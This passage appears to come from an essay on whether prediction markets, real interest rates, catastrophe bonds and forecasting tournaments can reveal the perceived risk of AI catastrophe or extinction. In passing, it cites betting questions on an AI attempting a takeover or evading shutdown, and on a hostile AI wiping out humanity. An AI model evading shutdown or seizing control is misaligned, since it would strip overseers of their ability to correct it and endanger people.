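Someone who borrows $100 for 13 years at 3% above inflation repays $147, against $200 under Caplan's terms. Extinction would cancel both debts, so anyone who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation does better with the loan, however likely she thinks extinction is. She may still take the bet because she can't get the loan or wants the publicity, so the terms of the bet are poor evidence of her beliefs.

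Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and argues that people who took the danger seriously would do so. His argument holds only for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who has logarithmic utility, can borrow without interest, and earns the same income before and after the date when the world might end should spend 2 / (2 − q) times her income in the first period, where q is the probability of doom. If she puts that probability at 20%, she should spend 11% more than she earns. At 50%, she should spend 33% more, and interest would reduce both figures. Neither amount is massive debt, and she will probably have to pay it back. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous Manifold user, also considers heavy borrowing a bad idea even for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

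### Refuge tickets

Robin Hanson looked for a tradable asset that people could use before a catastrophe and would still value when one was close. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there, and it would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Traders could buy tickets years ahead for the amateur places, as well as tickets to an ordinary resort.

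Some tickets would be valid only after a stated event, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of such a ticket to a resort would rise with the chance of that event, while the price of one to a refuge would rise with both that chance and the chance that the event would be followed by a disaster in which the refuge could save lives.

For example, suppose a resort ticket costs $1,000 if it is always valid and $100 if it is valid only after a break. That implies a 10% chance of a break. If a refuge ticket with the same condition costs $500, its buyers would pay $5,000 for a place once relations had broken down. If they value their own lives at $5 million, and a place in the refuge raises their chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points, the price implies a 0.2% chance of disaster during the stay:

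$5,000 / (0.5 × $5,000,000) = 0.2%

The calculation requires guesses about how much buyers value their lives and how well the refuge would protect them. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that the staff would turn them away, the same price implies a 0.4% chance of disaster. One reader of the proposal predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets.

The refuge has only thirty places, so Miller's problem of scarce shares also applies, and the most frightened and the richest people may set the ticket price. Hanson proposes trading the tickets in subsidised markets and accepts that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost of the refuge.

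The price of a refuge ticket reflects only disasters that the refuge might protect people from, so the tickets would be more useful for predicting pandemics or nuclear war than an AI takeover. A mine might protect people from a virus, but if traders think a hostile AI would find the mine, they won't pay more for a place in it as the risk of a takeover grows.

### Armstrong's objection

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong accepts that refuge tickets might partly solve the problem of collecting. He thinks a more serious problem is that a market does little to punish people who underestimate the danger, because those who bet on a disaster make money only if it happens. People who overestimate the danger lose money gradually, as they should.

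Suppose a survivable disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and traders can buy one-year Yes shares for half a cent, a quarter of what they are worth. A pessimist who spends 1% of her wealth on these shares every year has a 67% chance of seeing no disaster for twenty years. If so, she will have lost 18% of her wealth, while the people who sold to her will have made a small profit every year. Better forecasters tend to gain money in an ordinary market, but in this one they would probably lose money for decades.

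Armstrong's mechanism makes disasters look less likely than they are, and the longshot bias does the opposite. Too few disaster contracts have settled to measure which effect is larger.

### Near misses and warning signs

Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead. His examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars that involve nuclear powers, and accidents in nuclear plants or biology laboratories. These events happen repeatedly and leave people alive to collect, so traders lose money whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

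Manifold has a question of this kind on whether a botched AI takeover or an attempt to evade shutdown will kill more than 100 people before 2050. In June 2026, Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed it at 27% with 54 traders.

To estimate the chance of a successful takeover from this price, a reader would need to know what share of attempts fail. Suppose attempts are independent and come at a steady rate, and every failure kills more than 100 people. If nine in ten attempts fail, a 27% chance of at least one failure implies about a 3% chance of at least one success. If half fail, the chance of at least one success is also 27%.

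The failure rate is also likely to change as AI improves. A more capable system might fail less often, so the price of a near-miss contract could fall while the danger grew. A near miss could also reduce the danger by frightening companies into taking precautions.

Scrooge McDuck has tried a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes. He assumes that deaths from AI follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do, so the chance of a disaster falls steadily as its size increases. If traders gave a 20% chance to 1,000 deaths and a 5% chance to 100,000, the chance would fall by a factor of four for every hundredfold increase in deaths. Extending this pattern to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about 0.17%.

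The extrapolation fails if Yudkowsky is right that AI would probably kill either few people or everyone. The prices for smaller disasters could then be the same whether the chance of extinction was 0.17% or 10%. Scrooge McDuck reasonably doubts that anyone knows enough to be confident of such a jump, but assuming a smooth curve also requires some confidence.

His markets have also had few traders. At one point, the market probability was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and 55% for at least 1,000, although the first can't happen without the second. The wording leaves room for dispute too. When someone asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, he had not yet decided.

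Others prefer to bet on political responses to AI. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions on an international moratorium by the end of 2033 and on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Traders could collect on either, but the value of money after the event can still distort the price. Consider someone who gives a moratorium a 20% chance of passing, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A dollar is more likely to be of use to her after a moratorium, so she would pay up to

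(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31

or 31 cents, for a contract that she gives a 20% chance of paying. If many traders think as she does, the moratorium will look more likely than any of them believes.

### Extinction questions on Manifold

Manifold has many questions on extinction itself, where Yes buyers can hardly ever collect. If traders cared only about winning mana, the site's play money, by holding to settlement, none of them would buy Yes. In June 2026, however, Accrue listed a question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. It had far more trading than the same creator's question on the 2026 NBA championship. (Accrue shows the volume as $4.2 million, but the amounts are in mana.)

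Hardly anyone has a reason to correct that 14%. A trader who was certain of survival would have to wait more than seventy years to collect on No. If mana earned 4% a year elsewhere, she would not buy No until Yes cost about 94 cents. A few people who buy Yes to express an opinion can therefore keep the price up indefinitely. Scrooge McDuck says these questions "trade more like opinion polls", and a comment on Kendiukhov's list calls them "mana-weighted polls". The comparison seems right, although the respondents choose themselves and those with more mana count for more.

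The prices also contradict each other. On a Manifold question about extinction from any cause before 2030, the creator noted that the price was lower than on a question about extinction caused by AI. He blamed the incentives, which he thought turn against accuracy when the subject is extinction. (He could imagine one case in which Yes pays, where all humans have uploaded their minds to computers and no biological ones remain.)

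One calculation multiplied several Metaculus forecasts together and got a 3.6% chance of extinction from AI this decade. Metaculus's direct question gave only 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100. People on Metaculus compete for scores rather than money, but they can't enjoy a good score after extinction either, which may explain part of the gap. Ordinary inconsistency between questions could explain the rest.

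A question on which organisation would be to blame has even stranger prices. In May 2026, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders, who put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google at 35%. The thirteen prices added up to 365%, although under the main rule only one organisation can win. In an ordinary market, a trader could make a sure profit by buying No on all thirteen, but here the bets would pay out only after everyone had died.

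Some question writers have tried to let traders profit without waiting for the outcome. Yudkowsky wrote a question on Manifold about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2030. Manifold will cancel the question in 2027 and return everyone's stakes. Until then, a trader who buys Yes and sells at a higher price can use the profit elsewhere on the site. At one point this question stood at 13%, while another with the same deadline and no early cancellation stood at 5%. The chance to profit from resale may have raised the price, but the kind of people who follow Yudkowsky may also have raised it.

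Traders can also bet on the price of his question. It stood at 21% on 27 September 2023, and a second question asks whether it will be higher in the third quarter of 2026. Accrue listed the second question at 12% in June 2026. That low price doesn't necessarily mean that traders had become less worried, because less time remained before 2030. If the danger per year had stayed the same, the first question's price would have fallen from 21% to about 12% by then.

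Another Manifold question will pay according to a poll in 2100, in which experts say what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. Survivors can collect, but the poll will include only people in worlds that survived. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control, with no risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 60% risk. The overall risk is 30%. But AI is more often easy to control in the worlds that survive, so even if the experts can tell which kind of world they live in, their average answer across surviving worlds will be about 17%.

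Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* covers only outcomes in which humanity survives, so traders would still be around to collect. The question has resolved as N/A, but according to its title it will resolve again in 2060.

Manifold's general record can't show whether any of these prices are accurate. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that figure covers only settled questions. Unless everyone uploads their mind to a computer, every extinction question that anyone settles will settle No, so a forecaster who always answered 0% would have a perfect record on the settled ones.

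## Do interest rates, insurance prices or tournaments supply what these markets miss?

The US government bond market avoids several problems of small AI contracts because it is enormous, professionals watch it all day, and anyone can sell as easily as buy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be far higher than they are if investors expected AI to transform the economy or end the world.

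### Why doom and riches should both raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be dead in a few years has no reason to save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer has little reason to save either. In both cases people lend less, and borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule, shown here with extinction as a separate term (Chow and colleagues count it as part of ρ):

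r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to let their spending vary from year to year.

Suppose ρ is 1%, consumption grows by 2% a year and σ is 1. With no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone comes to believe there is a 2% chance of extinction each year, or about 45% over thirty years, the rate rises to 5%. If people are instead sure that AI will raise growth to 30% a year, the rate rises to 31%.

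The level of the interest rate doesn't show whether people expect AI to bring extinction or rapid growth. In an online post from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a fuller version of the model in which transformative AI brings either extinction or 30% growth. Raising the chance that such AI causes extinction from 0 to 100% moved the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because an extra dollar would be worth nothing after extinction and almost nothing after ten years of 30% growth, which would make people about fourteen times richer.

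### What they inferred in 2023

The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The model gave 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, so the amount that AI adds is more informative than the level:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
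| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and not much to it arriving within thirty to fifty. They estimated that if investors were wrong, traders could make about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

The evidence for the growth half of the argument is fairly good over the range economists have observed. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth, although the data points overlap heavily and none shows growth anywhere near 30%.

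The evidence that fear of extinction raises real interest rates is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on extinction risk itself. They also note that disasters people survive are thought to lower real rates, because people save as a precaution. Fear of an AI accident that kills a tenth of humanity could therefore offset some of the effect of fearing extinction.

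### What rates have done since

The 10-year real interest rate changed little for almost three years, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 1.843% at a US Treasury auction in November 2025 (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). It then rose to 2.903% at an auction of the same kind of bond on 19 November 2026, the highest auction result since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). Four days later, the 30-year real rate was 3.19%, about twice its level when Chow and colleagues wrote (*US-Anleihen*, 2026).

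AI probably explains only a small part of the 1.6-point rise. If it explained the whole rise, the table would imply a chance above 20% of transformative AI within about twenty years. The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. If those shares held for the whole period since 2022, hopes of faster growth would have added about 0.2 points, less than half of what the model adds for a 10% chance by 2043.

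Most of the rest of AI's effect on interest rates comes from borrowing. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links high real rates across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing billions for data centres pushes rates up whether or not the data centres ever produce anything transformative, so a rise caused by AI need not reflect a belief in short timelines.

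Others think AI has little to do with the rise in yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, and blames government deficits. One week is weak evidence, since investors could sell AI shares over new rules for data centres without changing their expectations for the next thirty years. Inflation and an expected increase in the central bank's rate also pushed yields up that autumn.

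The 30-year rate had risen to 2.75% by March 2026. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was high for the past 20 or 25 years but nothing like what one would see if investors shared the views common in San Francisco. He added that even an astounding growth rate of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates. Interest rates can therefore provide evidence against a near-certain explosion in growth, but they are too coarse a measure to distinguish a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance.

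### Who would correct the rate?

Bond prices depend on the beliefs of people with money, and few of them may have thought about transformative AI. Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth expect it within five years, which in the model would justify rates 13 percentage points higher, and everyone else ignores the possibility. If the rate is a wealth-weighted average, those investors raise it by about a quarter of a percentage point. The 10-year real rate rose by more than that in ten days in November 2026, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

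The believers could bet more by selling long-term bonds short. Chow and colleagues describe a fund of inflation-linked bonds that would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three points. But a short seller gains only when other investors change their minds, and she must pay to hold her position while she waits. Someone who began at the end of 2022 had gained almost nothing by November 2025. If she held on for another year, her gain by the same rule of thumb would be roughly 30% before costs, quite possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

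An investor betting on higher rates also risks having to close the position after a temporary fall in rates. And if AI kills everyone before other investors notice the danger, she never collects. Chow and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the takeover were very sudden and investors were very inattentive. That is fair, but the waiting costs alone could keep a small group of believers from moving a market in which private investors held about $17 trillion of bonds.

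### Yields fell when AI models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If AI progress raises interest rates, we would expect yields to rise when a company releases an impressive model.

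Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' expected date for general AI moved closer afterward. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where it did. Yields changed little after the other 13.

On the simplest reading, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd effect of faster progress.

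Safe interest rates could also fall for other reasons. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer. Good news about AI might also make the US government's finances look healthier and its bonds look safer.

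Growth could also fail to raise rates if it consists mainly of new things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable no matter how rich people become. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2040 has a strong reason to save.

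The result rests on only thirty dates, and removing two or three of them can make it statistically insignificant. But it still weakens the original argument considerably, because if good news about AI can lower rates, low rates are not strong evidence that investors expect little from AI.

### Share prices and extinction

Extinction would make shares worthless, but faster growth could raise or lower their price. Growth increases future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption, a share is worth about 1 / (r − g) times its yearly dividend, where r is the interest rate. Suppose the rate of time preference, ρ, is 1% and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, is 0.5. Raising growth from 2% to 5% then raises the interest rate from 5% to 11%, and the share price falls from 33 times the dividend to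 17. If σ is 1, faster growth doesn't change the ratio. A high share price for an AI company is therefore compatible with almost any view of the danger.

Robin Hanson comments in Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* that speculative markets would not price extinction at all, because it destroys every asset and every investor. This is correct for the relative prices of assets that pay at the same time. Suppose a bond and a share are each due to pay in ten years, and everyone comes to see a 20% chance of extinction before then. Both lose a fifth of their value today, so the ratio between their prices stays the same. The fall appears only in comparison with money that people can spend now, which is the comparison an interest rate measures. Hanson's comment therefore rules out most market signals of extinction, but interest rates could still reflect the risk, at least in theory.

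Hanson was discussing an attempt by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang to work out the chance of large economic disasters from share returns and other US data. In their model, the chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years is

1 − exp(−0.734 × T × (1 − L)^α)

They estimated α at 23.17, which gives a 57% chance of losing at least 15% of capital within fifty years. Hanson extended the formula to 200 years and found a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half. But with an α of 6.27, which other economists had estimated from actual slumps, he found that the chance rose to 85%.

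The data from 1947 to 2008 contain no shock of that size, so the answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. Hanson asked how likely extinction could be if almost nothing ever destroys 95% of capital. He conceded that the curve would miss very large disasters if they followed a different pattern from small ones, as people who fear a sudden AI takeover expect.

### Catastrophe bonds

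An insurer can pass the risk of a huge hurricane to investors by selling a catastrophe bond. The investors put up, say, $100 million, which stays in safe assets for three years, and the insurer pays them a yearly premium on top of the interest. If a hurricane of a specified strength hits a specified coast in that time, the insurer keeps the money. Otherwise the investors get it back. They are much like a trader who buys No in a prediction market with full collateral and earns interest while she waits.

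If the premium is 6% a year and the chance of losing everything is 2%, investors earn the other 4% for bearing a risk that could wipe out their stake. Reading that premium as the probability of the disaster would overstate the danger threefold. The premium can also rise when the danger hasn't, because investors may have less money to offer after an expensive storm.

Catastrophe bonds show that real-money markets can handle rare disasters when the winner survives to collect, specialists can model the risk from past events, and somebody needs the cover enough to pay more than its expected payout. The last condition gives both sides a reason to trade.

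The World Bank tried the same method for pandemics in 2017, selling $320 million of bonds. The riskier ones paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. COVID-19 triggered a payout of about $130 million in 2020, but only after the outbreak had met conditions on its length, deaths and spread between countries. So even for an insurable disaster, the price depended on the contract's terms as well as the danger. No insurer would buy protection through an extinction bond, because the payout would come after everyone was dead.

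### Tournaments and the problem of unanswerable questions

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities and the organisers reward the most accurate. A sceptic who thinks a disaster has a 0.1% chance can enter 0.1%, as on Metaculus, without buying No at 97 cents and waiting. But her reward is usually small, and for a question about 2100 it may never come. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently speaking for Metaculus, said the site encourages forecasters to enter their true beliefs on questions where extinction distorts the incentives, but a forecaster who ignores this request loses nothing.

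Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a partial remedy in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), which rewards each forecaster for predicting the answer of another group of capable forecasters. If she predicts a 5% chance of a disaster and the other group's median is 2%, her penalty depends on the three-point gap, and the organisers can pay her immediately. If she believes the other group is trying hard to find the truth, her best guess of its answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

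On questions with checkable answers, people rewarded this way forecast about as well as people scored against the outcomes. The researchers then used the method to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save, a number nobody can observe directly.

Reciprocal scoring works badly for someone who knows something others don't. If a researcher has private evidence that a disaster has a 30% chance, and she expects the other group to answer 1%, she will score best by answering 1% too. In a market, she could at least profit by disagreeing. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at getting careful effort from people who share the same information than at bringing out bad news early.

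The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 80 experts on various risks. Participants forecast alone, debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then debated in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

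The gap between the two groups had hardly narrowed after months of paid argument. A market between equally wealthy groups might have settled near 1.7%, a figure neither group believed. The tournament published both medians and the reasons behind them, which are more useful than a single price to a reader who wants to know why informed people disagree.

### Were the early forecasts of AI progress too low?

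Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The institute's 2025 follow-up compared their forecasts with results on several AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

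In 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move tournament forecasts of AI capabilities earlier. It is a weaker reason to raise forecasts of extinction, since a person can be wrong about how well AI systems will score in mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of them. The experts forecast capabilities more accurately and were also more worried, but a handful of related benchmarks can't show that they were right about the danger.

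### Why the AGI dates differ by two decades

Forecasts made within a few months of each other in 2026 put AGI anywhere from before 2029 to 2050:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, June | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 73% before 2031 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

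Most of the gap probably comes from differences in definition. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when most of its panel will agree that AI outperforms a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus question with the later date requires a system to assemble a model car, among other tests, while the one with the earlier date has easier tests and no robotics. Kalshi's contract requires only that a company make the claim.

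The price of the announcement contract and the forecast on the harder Metaculus question can easily both be right. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a system passes Metaculus's tests before 2031, and a 90% chance that some company announces AGI by then if one does. Kalshi's price of 73 cents then implies a 62% chance of an announcement even if no system passes, which is not unreasonable given that thousands of companies are free to make the claim.

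Locked money tends to pull the price of a likely event down towards 50 cents, so it can't explain why Kalshi's price is so high. Traders' preference for buying Yes may explain some of it. Metaculus has neither problem, but its question has become outdated. Its median date was around the middle of 2030 in early 2025. By July 2026 the median was more than two years later, although AI systems had beaten one benchmark after another in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi noticed a similar pattern in their data. Even around the releases after which this date moved later, other Metaculus questions suggested that AI was advancing faster than forecasters had expected.
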